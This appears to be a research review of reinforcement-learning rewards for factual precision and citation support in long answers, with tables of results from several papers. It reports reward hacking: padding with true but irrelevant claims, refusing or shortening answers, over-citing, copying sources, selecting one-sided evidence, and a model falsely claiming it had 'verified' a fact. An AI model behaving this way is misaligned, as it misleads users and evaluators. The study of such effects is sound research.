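- The first term is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero. An answer with no claims therefore scores 0, and one with a single correct claim scores only 0.5.
- The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole term.
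- The third term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer by the original model. The judge is also the original model, and its role is to catch answers that are accurate but unhelpful.

An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The choice of $\lambda$ can decide whether a short, accurate answer beats a longer one with errors. The table leaves out the third term.

| Answer | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
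|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 claims supported | 0.909 | 0.933 | 1.149 |
| 40 of 50 claims supported | 0.784 | 0.821 | 1.156 |

The short answer gets a much higher reward with $\lambda=0.01$, but with $\lambda=0.1$ the long answer scores slightly higher despite its ten unsupported claims. A larger $\lambda$ also encourages adding less certain claims. If 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding another raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 86% with $\lambda=0$, or 77% with $\lambda=0.1$.

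VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for online training. The researchers ran its steps in parallel on 32 high-end GPUs and cut the time to under five seconds.

### DPO and GRPO compared

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the most accurate of ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts. They then trained one version with DPO and another with GRPO. For DPO, they paired answers of similar length that differed as much as possible in precision.

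DPO raised precision from the original model's 45.0% to 67.8%, and GRPO raised it to 68.1%. But GPT-4o chose the DPO version over the original model only 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. The main GRPO model was trained with $\lambda$ = 0 and $\mu$ = 0.1, so its reward has no term for detail.

Online training alone may not explain the 17-point gap in helpfulness, because the DPO pairs took no account of relevance. When the researchers ran GRPO with a reward for precision alone, it won 43.5% of its comparisons. By this rough comparison, online training accounts for about 6 points of the gap and the relevance term for about 11.

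| GRPO reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
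| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23% more supported ones.

### True but irrelevant

The version trained on precision and detail is the best in the table when judged only by its claims. But it has the lowest win rate, because it added true general statements that were less relevant to the question.

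In an early experiment, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, that it had few details about his work, and that it could explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore gives such an answer a high score because it doesn't measure relevance. A model could also score well by answering every prompt with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

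The relevance term reduces this padding but may not remove it. On FACTORY's hard prompts, the main model's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, but it won only 47.1% of its comparisons. Training supplied no new facts, so the model must have either stated facts it had previously left out or chosen easier, more general claims. The low win rate suggests some of the increase came from general claims.

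The paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York show both effects. The original model named a founder and gave a figure for annual emergency visits, both of which the researchers identify as invented. The trained model left out these details but wrote that the hospital had adapted to the needs of the city. In its reasoning, it wrote that it had already "verified" the hospital's address, although it had no search tool.

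The researchers used different models to score answers in training and in the final evaluation, so the gains are less likely to come from the quirks of one scoring model. However, both stages used VeriScore's method, and no human checked the results.

### Does the improvement appear in other models?

*Only Say What You Know* tests a VeriScore-based reward from the Meta paper and a binary reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). The binary reward gives an answer one of two scores after comparing it with retrieved evidence. The table shows VeriScore's $F_1@K$, averaged over five sets of prompts.

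| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

How much the two rewards help seems to depend on the model. Both clearly helped Llama 3.1 8B, the model family used in the original experiment. They made little difference to the two smaller Qwen models and helped the largest one slightly.

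The researchers who ran these tests were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to find the best settings for the two rewards. Their method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write the answer from the reliable steps. It scored 71.8 on Llama 3.1 8B and 73.1 on Qwen3-14B. Models trained to abstain scored 24 to 44, partly because an answer with no supported claims scores 0 on $F_1@K$.

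### Saying less

The Meta researchers warn that a reward for precision can make answers shorter, but their precision-only model made more supported claims than the original. One likely reason is the 1 in the reward's denominator, which gives a refusal no reward and a very short answer only a modest one. By contrast, an all-or-nothing reward that gives 1 to any answer without an unsupported claim gives a refusal the full reward.

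Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a reward for long answers. They subtracted up to 0.2 if an answer contained little information and another 0.2 for formatting errors. A brief answer with no unsupported claims could still earn 0.8, while a detailed one with a single unsupported claim earned 0 at best.

Training included short questions at the same time, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. Guessing therefore earns more on average than refusing if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. After training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9%, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On the much harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% and correct answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model had little chance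 of answering those questions correctly, so refusing most of them earned more reward.

The next table shows how Qwen3-4B's long answers changed. The claim counts are calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct.

| Test | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers with no unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 | 47.1% → 79.4% |
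| LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |

Unsupported claims fell sharply on all three tests. On the first two, the model also made 45% and 30% fewer supported claims. The result for biographies looks better than it is, because the trained model refused about 30% of the requests and refusals count as correct in the last column. Perhaps only 14% of the requests produced a biography with no unsupported claims.

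Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to prevent short answers. The first gave a bonus if a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, but answers didn't get longer. The researchers suggest that the original answers contained so many false claims that the judge preferred the shorter ones. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the methods the researchers compared.

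Refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model didn't correctly refuse any unanswerable questions. A developer who trains a model this way may therefore need to keep the instruction in every prompt.

### Rewarding coverage with a checklist

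In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang and colleagues tried to make leaving things out costly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a list of points that a good answer to a question should cover, and a third model merged the two lists. The coverage score gives priority to the required points:

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t}&\text{if } r_c<r_t\\[6pt]0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t}&\text{if } r_c=r_t\end{cases}$$

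Here the answer contains $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones. Optional points count only when the answer covers every required point. If a checklist has no optional points, the highest score is 0.8.

The researchers compared several rewards. The grounding-only reward, $G$, is 1 if the answer has no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. The rubric-only reward is $C$. The mixed reward is $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$, where $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

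> **Illustration.** *The answers are invented.* Suppose a checklist has eight required and four optional points.
>
> | Answer | Grounding-only | Rubric-only | Mixed |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Covers four required points, all sentences supported, loses to the original answer | 1 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
> | Covers all twelve points, one sentence unsupported, beats the original answer | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
> | States no facts, loses to the original answer | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

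The mixed reward still scores a complete answer with one unsupported sentence no higher than an answer with no facts. The researchers gave very short answers a fixed penalty to block the most obvious shortcut. When they had earlier trained a DeepSeek model on grounding alone, its answers shrank within a few training steps.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three columns are averages over FACTS Grounding, LongFact and two sets of biographies. The last two show how the training transferred to CL-bench, in which models complete tasks from supplied material, and to creative writing.

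| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Adapted Meta reward | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Mixed | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |

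The grounding-only reward almost doubled the share of fully grounded answers but lowered coverage, while the rubric-only reward did the reverse. The mixed reward improved both modestly. The results for the adapted Meta reward aren't a fair test of the original, because the researchers replaced its precision term with the all-or-nothing $G$.

GRPO's group comparison may explain why the mixed reward favored coverage. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. If every answer contained an unsupported sentence, $G$ was 0 for all eight, so only coverage and the judge's preference affected which answers GRPO reinforced. This is probably common with long answers.

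### Transfer to other tasks

Training on grounding alone made Qwen3-4B worse at both of the other tasks, while the rubric-only reward helped most. Creative writing doesn't need sources, so a model that has learned to avoid unsupported sentences may write too cautiously. The rubric-only model's success matters less for factual reports, because fewer than one in ten of its answers on the factual tests were fully grounded.

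The researchers also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The grounding-only reward raised its share of fully grounded answers from 0.206 to 0.512 but cut coverage from 0.364 to 0.163. With the mixed reward, the share of fully grounded answers rose to 0.382 and coverage rose to 0.461.

A simpler reward that gave equal weight to grounding and coverage did better than the mixed reward on this model's factual tests, scoring 0.499 and 0.457. It did worse on CL-bench and creative writing, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent on some of this model's creative-writing scores. The simpler reward may be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants accurate reports.

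### Near-zero scores when writing from memory

One of the two biography tests required the model to write from memory. Every trained version of Qwen3-4B did very badly on it, with less than 1% of answers fully grounded and coverage below 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little information the model contains about the people in the test.

But the untrained model scored about 0.10 for grounding and 0.39 for coverage on the same test. Either training damaged recall under every reward, or the researchers tested the untrained model under different conditions. The second explanation is plausible because the larger DeepSeek model scored only about 0.05 for coverage before training.

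This test also accounts for about 70% of the apparent drop in coverage under the grounding-only reward. Without the test, that reward lowered coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and the mixed reward raised it from 0.48 to 0.65, a much larger gain than when the test is included. The loss is still clear on FACTS Grounding, where the grounding-only reward cut coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and halved the number of factual sentences.

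The DeepSeek model shows that grounding scores can rise even when answers say very little. After training with the adapted Meta reward, the biographies it wrote from memory shrank from about 13 factual sentences to four. None of the biographies had been fully grounded before training. Afterward, one judge rated 16% of them fully grounded and the other 41%, but they covered less than 3% of the expected points.

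### A reward that doesn't search during training

A checklist written by a stronger model may include facts that the model being trained hasn't learned, which could encourage guessing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built their checklists from facts the model could already produce. They had the base model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept those that were both supported and important. For Qwen2.5-14B, this left about 11 facts per question. They also used the checked claims to train a truthfulness model, which estimates how likely a claim is to be true without consulting sources.

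If an answer agrees with $c$ facts on the checklist, contradicts $x$ and omits $m$, the checklist rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{c}{c+x+m},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{c}{c+x}$$

The third factual reward, $R_{\text{truth}}$, is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. The best version weighted recall at ¼, precision at ¼ and truthfulness at ½, with smaller terms for general quality, length and format. For example, an answer that agrees with seven facts, contradicts one and omits three has a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.88. If its average truthfulness score is 0.80, its factual reward is 0.78.

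The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. Recall is VeriScore's recall at 64.

| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model shown ten examples) | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
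| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward alone produced the most accurate answers, but the judge usually preferred the base model's. With the combined reward, answers were somewhat less accurate but had much better coverage. Its high win rate is less impressive than it seems because it was compared with a base model that had not been fine-tuned.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model with a simpler reward that combined FActScore with a reward for the number of claims. This reward did about as well as their own method, with an $F_1@64$ of 0.685 on LongFact and 0.247 on FACTORY, compared with 0.692 and 0.242. Their method's clearer advantage is speed. A training step took 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 when FActScore supplied the reward. Preparing the checklists and the models that score answers took about 20 hours,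 but the time saved per step would make up for this after about 78 steps.

The method still depends on searches done beforehand, and it inherits errors from that preparation. The truthfulness model classified 83% of claims correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims. The same language model checked both the training claims and the final results, so the evaluation may repeat some of the mistakes made in checking the training claims.

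The checklists also leave out anything the base model didn't state correctly in its eight answers. This avoids rewarding the model for facts it doesn't know, but an answer can get a perfect recall score and still omit something the reader needs. Li and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately and suggest adding retrieved facts or human annotations where the model needs outside knowledge.

### Copying from the source

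When a model writes from supplied documents, it can also get a high score for support by copying sentences from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as another form of reward hacking and proposes a reward that gives no credit for copied or empty sentences. The reward compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so good writing elsewhere in the answer can't raise a copied sentence's score.

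## Can models be trained to cite sources that support their claims?

Yes. In experiments with retrieved or supplied text, training raised the share of claims that the cited sources supported, usually without making the answers less correct. However, automatic judges measured most of these gains. Rewarding citations can teach a model to cite more text than it needs or to leave out correct answers. A claim can also be false even when the cited source supports it.

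### References that help the rater

Early systems cited sources partly to make their claims easier for human raters to check. A rater can compare a claim with a cited passage in a minute or two, whereas checking it from scratch can take a long search.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search, open links and copy passages, and then wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited those passages. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

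Raters compared two answers to the same question. In the full procedure, they judged how trustworthy each source was, marked how well each claim was supported, and then decided which answer was more useful overall. They did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

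The reward model learned only from the final overall choice. Nakano and colleagues tried having it predict some of the other ratings too, but this didn't make it significantly more accurate. Its single score therefore had to combine support, usefulness and clarity. Singhal and colleagues later found that a reward model trained on these comparisons gave scores that closely tracked answer length.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time and, with the references removed, to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the sources supported the claims. Nakano and colleagues didn't test directly for invented details in the ELI5 answers, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot.

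Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters about support more directly. Their model, GopherCite, gives a short answer with one quotation from a web page. The software allows only exact copies of the retrieved text, so the model can't invent a quotation, but it can choose one that doesn't support the answer. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The reward model learned to predict which answers raters preferred and whether each answer met both conditions.

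The table shows the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that usually have short answers.

| Version of GopherCite | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best version, choosing among 64 or 16 answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |
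| Declining about 30% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

Each test had only about 120 questions, so most of these figures have a margin of error of six to eight points. Reinforcement learning helped, but having the reward model choose among many answers helped more. On Natural Questions, the best result came from combining this selection method with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

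GopherCite declines to answer when the reward model's score for its best answer falls below a threshold. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also withholds some good ones. On Natural Questions, when the model answers 70% of questions, 90% of those answers are good. That gives good answers to 63% of all questions, compared with 80% when the model answers everything. Declining is worthwhile if a badly supported answer is worse for the reader than no answer.

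### Separate rewards for facts and citations

Training on an overall preference reinforces everything in the winning answer, including any useless citations.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, replaced the overall judgment with three rewards. The model receives a question and five retrieved passages and writes an answer that cites them. It then gains or loses 0.2 points for

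- each expected fact, depending on whether the answer contains it
- each sentence, depending on whether the cited passages together support it
- each citation, depending on whether it contributes to that support.

The last two rewards use ALCE's definitions of citation recall and precision, with an entailment model as the judge. In the earlier lighthouse example, one of two sentences had support and one of three citations was useful. That answer would receive 0 for its sentences and −0.2 for its citations. Removing the redundant citation of passage B would raise the total by 0.2.

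Huang and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then fine-tuned it on its own best answers, and finally trained it with PPO. The "fine-grained" version applies each reward at the sentence or citation it scores. The "holistic" version adds up the same three rewards and gives the model only the total for the whole answer. Comparing the two versions tests the effect of where the rewards are applied, but not whether the three measures work better than a human preference.

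| Version | ASQA, expected facts | ASQA, citation recall | ASQA, citation precision | ELI5, expected facts | ELI5, citation recall | ELI5, citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 35.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Holistic | 37.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Fine-grained | 40.1% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

The fine-grained version improved on every measure on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose full answers combine several facts. On ELI5, its citation scores rose by 11 to 15 points, but its answers contained slightly fewer of the expected facts. Its gains were small on QAMPARI, a dataset whose answers are lists of names.

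The entailment model that supplied the citation rewards also measured the results, so the real improvement may be smaller than the measured one. Gao and colleagues had found that choosing answers by ALCE's citation recall raised the automatic score almost twice as much as the score from human raters.

### SelfCite: remove the source and see what changes

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, found a reward that needs no outside judge. The model answers a question about a long document and, after each statement, cites the numbers of the sentences it relies on. The reward for a citation is

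$$R(E)=\log p(s\mid E)-\log p(s\mid C\setminus E)$$

Here $s$ is the statement, $C$ is the full document and $E$ is the cited text. The probability that the model generates the statement is $p(s\mid E)$ given only the cited text, and $p(s\mid C\setminus E)$ given only the rest of the document. The reward is high if the cited text is sufficient for the model to generate the statement and the rest of the document is not.

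> **Illustration.** *The document and the numbers are invented.* A model reads a history of the lighthouse at Vessick Point and writes that the first electric lamp dates from 1931. With the full document, the probability of that statement is 0.40. The logarithms are natural ones.
>
> | Cited text | Probability with only this text | Probability without it | Reward |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | The sentence that dates the lamp | 0.36 | 0.02 | 2.89 |
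> | A sentence on the keepers' pay | 0.01 | 0.40 | −3.69 |
> | Both sentences | 0.38 | 0.02 | 2.94 |
> | The whole document | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

The reward is clearly higher for the right sentence than for the wrong one. But it does not penalize extra text, so in this example citing the entire document earns the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they were a single sentence.

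For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They then paired the answer with these citations with the original answer and trained the model using SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a reference model. Both answers contained the same statements, so the training didn't directly reward claims that are easier to support.

The training started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already learned to cite from labeled examples. Its citation F1, averaged over five datasets, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 after training, and to 79.1 when the best citations were also selected at the time of answering. The correctness of its answers hardly changed (69.6 before, 69.8 after). GPT-4o judged both measures but had no part in the reward, so the gain is less likely to come from exploiting the judge.

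This reward also tests whether the model's statement depends on the source, which a judge can't see from the finished text alone. Like other removal tests, it can fail if the document repeats a fact or the model has memorized it. When two sentences contain the same fact, the model gets little reward for citing only one of them and more for citing both.

### Rubrics for research agents

The methods described so far give the model its documents or, in WebGPT's case, a few copied passages. A deep research system has to find its own sources, and there is usually no list of expected facts for grading its report.

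Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained Qwen3-8B for this task. The model first imitated about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, which GPT-5 had written. The researchers then used GRPO with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each answer met them. The rubric score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k J_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

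where $J_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$ (0, 0.5 or 1) and $w_k$ is its weight. Criteria for faults can have negative weights. Suppose an answer fully meets two of three positive criteria and half meets the third, each with weight 1. It scores 0.83. If it also has a fault with weight −1, it scores 0.50.

The rubrics change during training. GPT-4.1 starts with a few criteria based on a web search. At each step, it compares several of the model's answers and the search results behind them, then adds criteria for new strengths and faults. The procedure drops any added criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps those that best distinguish the answers. Training also rewards citations that support relevant claims, and smaller checks cover formatting and the use of search.

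Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. The largest gain, from 72.3 to 88.3, was on SQAv2, a test of scientific literature reviews that scores citation precision and recall as well as content. This is encouraging for citation support, but the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better citations, or how much the citation reward contributed to it. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' criteria, so the model wasn't simply meeting GPT-4.1's standards.

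DR Tulu's lead over other open systems should be interpreted more cautiously, because part of it comes from citing sources at all. Tongyi Deep Research, a larger model, scored 46.5 on SQAv2, 42 points below DR Tulu, but it and the other open research models received zero for citations because they gave none.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes a stricter check for questions that researchers have built from a known chain of facts. An invented example would be a question about the birthplace of the architect who designed a certain lighthouse. The reward method splits the question into statements with missing names, then works in three steps:

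1. It checks whether the answer identifies each missing name.
2. It checks whether the cited web pages support each completed statement.
3. It checks whether the supported statements connect to the final answer.

The last step should make it harder to earn points with supported but irrelevant facts. But the method requires knowing the chain in advance, and a request for a report on, for example, the history of lighthouses has no such chain. This is why DR Tulu uses a language model to write its criteria.

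### Citing too much

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from SelfCite. The citations with the highest reward tended to be slightly longer than the originals, and a model can learn to write longer citations more easily than better ones. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the preferred ones. They tested the effect of this length balancing on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

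| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.8 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 105.7 |
| 2,000 examples, without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 examples, with length balancing | 63.6 | 75.3 | 195.2 |

Without balancing, precision fell by 15 points and the citations became almost twice as long. Balancing fixed this for a short training run, but with four times as many examples the citations grew even longer and almost all of the improvement disappeared.

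Citation length doesn't explain all of SelfCite's gains. Just choosing among the original model's citations raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 68.8. With a stricter limit that kept citations at about their original length, F1 still reached 66.4, so roughly half of the gain remained.

A reward for citation precision should discourage extra citations, but it doesn't eliminate them. Huang and colleagues sorted the citation errors in 30 answers from their best model. Judging from their percentages, there seem to have been 19 errors, of which six were redundant citations. In some of these cases, no retrieved passage was relevant, and the model answered from memory but cited the passages anyway.

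Commercial models that give more citations also don't necessarily give better ones. In the audit by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 4.2% of Gemini's. Outsiders don't know what rewards were used to train these models, so this can't be counted as evidence of reward gaming.

### Claiming too little

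A model can also improve its citation scores by avoiding claims that are hard to support. Huang and colleagues tested rewards that covered only facts or only citations. For this experiment, they trained a separate model on each dataset and skipped the PPO stage.

| Reward | ASQA, expected facts | ASQA, citation recall | QAMPARI, expected answers | QAMPARI, citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and citations | 40.2% | 77.7% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
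| Facts only | 41.3% | 49.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Citations only | 39.8% | 79.4% | 12.6% | 20.3% |

When rewarded only for its citations, the model found 28% fewer of the expected answers on QAMPARI, and its citations were no better. The loss of answers on ASQA was very small. When rewarded only for facts, the model wrote longer answers and its citations became much worse. Developers who want factual answers with good citations therefore have to reward both.

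A test on ExpertQA, the expert-written questions that Rao and colleagues also used, shows a subtler sign of the same problem. Before the final PPO stage, citations supported 63.5% of the model's 7,450 sentences. Afterwards they supported 66.1% of 6,256, so the number of supported sentences fell from about 4,730 to 4,140. Showing that the model dropped its hardest claims would also require rating the difficulty of each claim.

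GopherCite sometimes made a claim that was easy to support but didn't answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with that statement. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. On ELI5, the version trained with reinforcement learning also gave plausible answers less often as the reward model chose among more candidates.

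### Copying and one-sided evidence

Huang and colleagues noticed that their model's answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages after training, although they didn't measure by how much. Shao and colleagues say their negative criteria can catch and suppress faults such as word-for-word copying. That works only while some of the answers avoid copying. If they all copy, they get the same score on that criterion, and the procedure drops it.

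Staying close to the source didn't prevent misreading. Twelve of the 19 errors in the hand check were misinterpretations, in which the model found a relevant source but distorted its content. Ten of the twelve involved a single passage.

A judge shown only the evidence a model selected can't tell what the model left out. GopherCite's reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what the raters saw. Menick and colleagues note that an answer could cite one study and omit several that failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own training procedure encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. When asked whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought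 can make wishes come true.

Adding a second model as a reviewer may not help. Rasheed and colleagues argue that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a report is consistent with that evidence and miss errors in how the writer gathered it. They propose measuring whether a report discloses conflicting sources. The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest debate, in which another model searches for evidence against a claim, but neither project trained a model that way. Research agents may also learn to satisfy the particular model that grades them, and the DR Tulu benchmark scores neither show this nor rule it out.

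### Supported but false

An answer can be supported by its cited source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both truthful and informative. The original Gopher model, without search or citation training, scored 21.2% for truthful and informative answers. GopherCite answered more of the questions, but a smaller share of its answers were truthful (22.4% compared with 31.0%).

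GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Requiring the model to quote a source makes such errors more likely. Few web pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer.

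WebGPT did better than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. WebGPT's raters were told to consider whether a source was trustworthy, while GopherCite's developers did not try to filter out unreliable pages. The instruction to raters may have helped, but the two projects used different models, raters and answer formats, so it is unclear from this comparison why WebGPT scored higher.

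TruthfulQA is unusually hard, and most questions don't invite a quotation from a novel. But training can also improve support without improving accuracy on ordinary expert questions. On ExpertQA, the full training by Huang and colleagues raised the share of sentences with support from 51.3% to 66.1%, so readers could check more of what the model wrote. FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy, stayed almost the same (83.5% before and 83.8% after).
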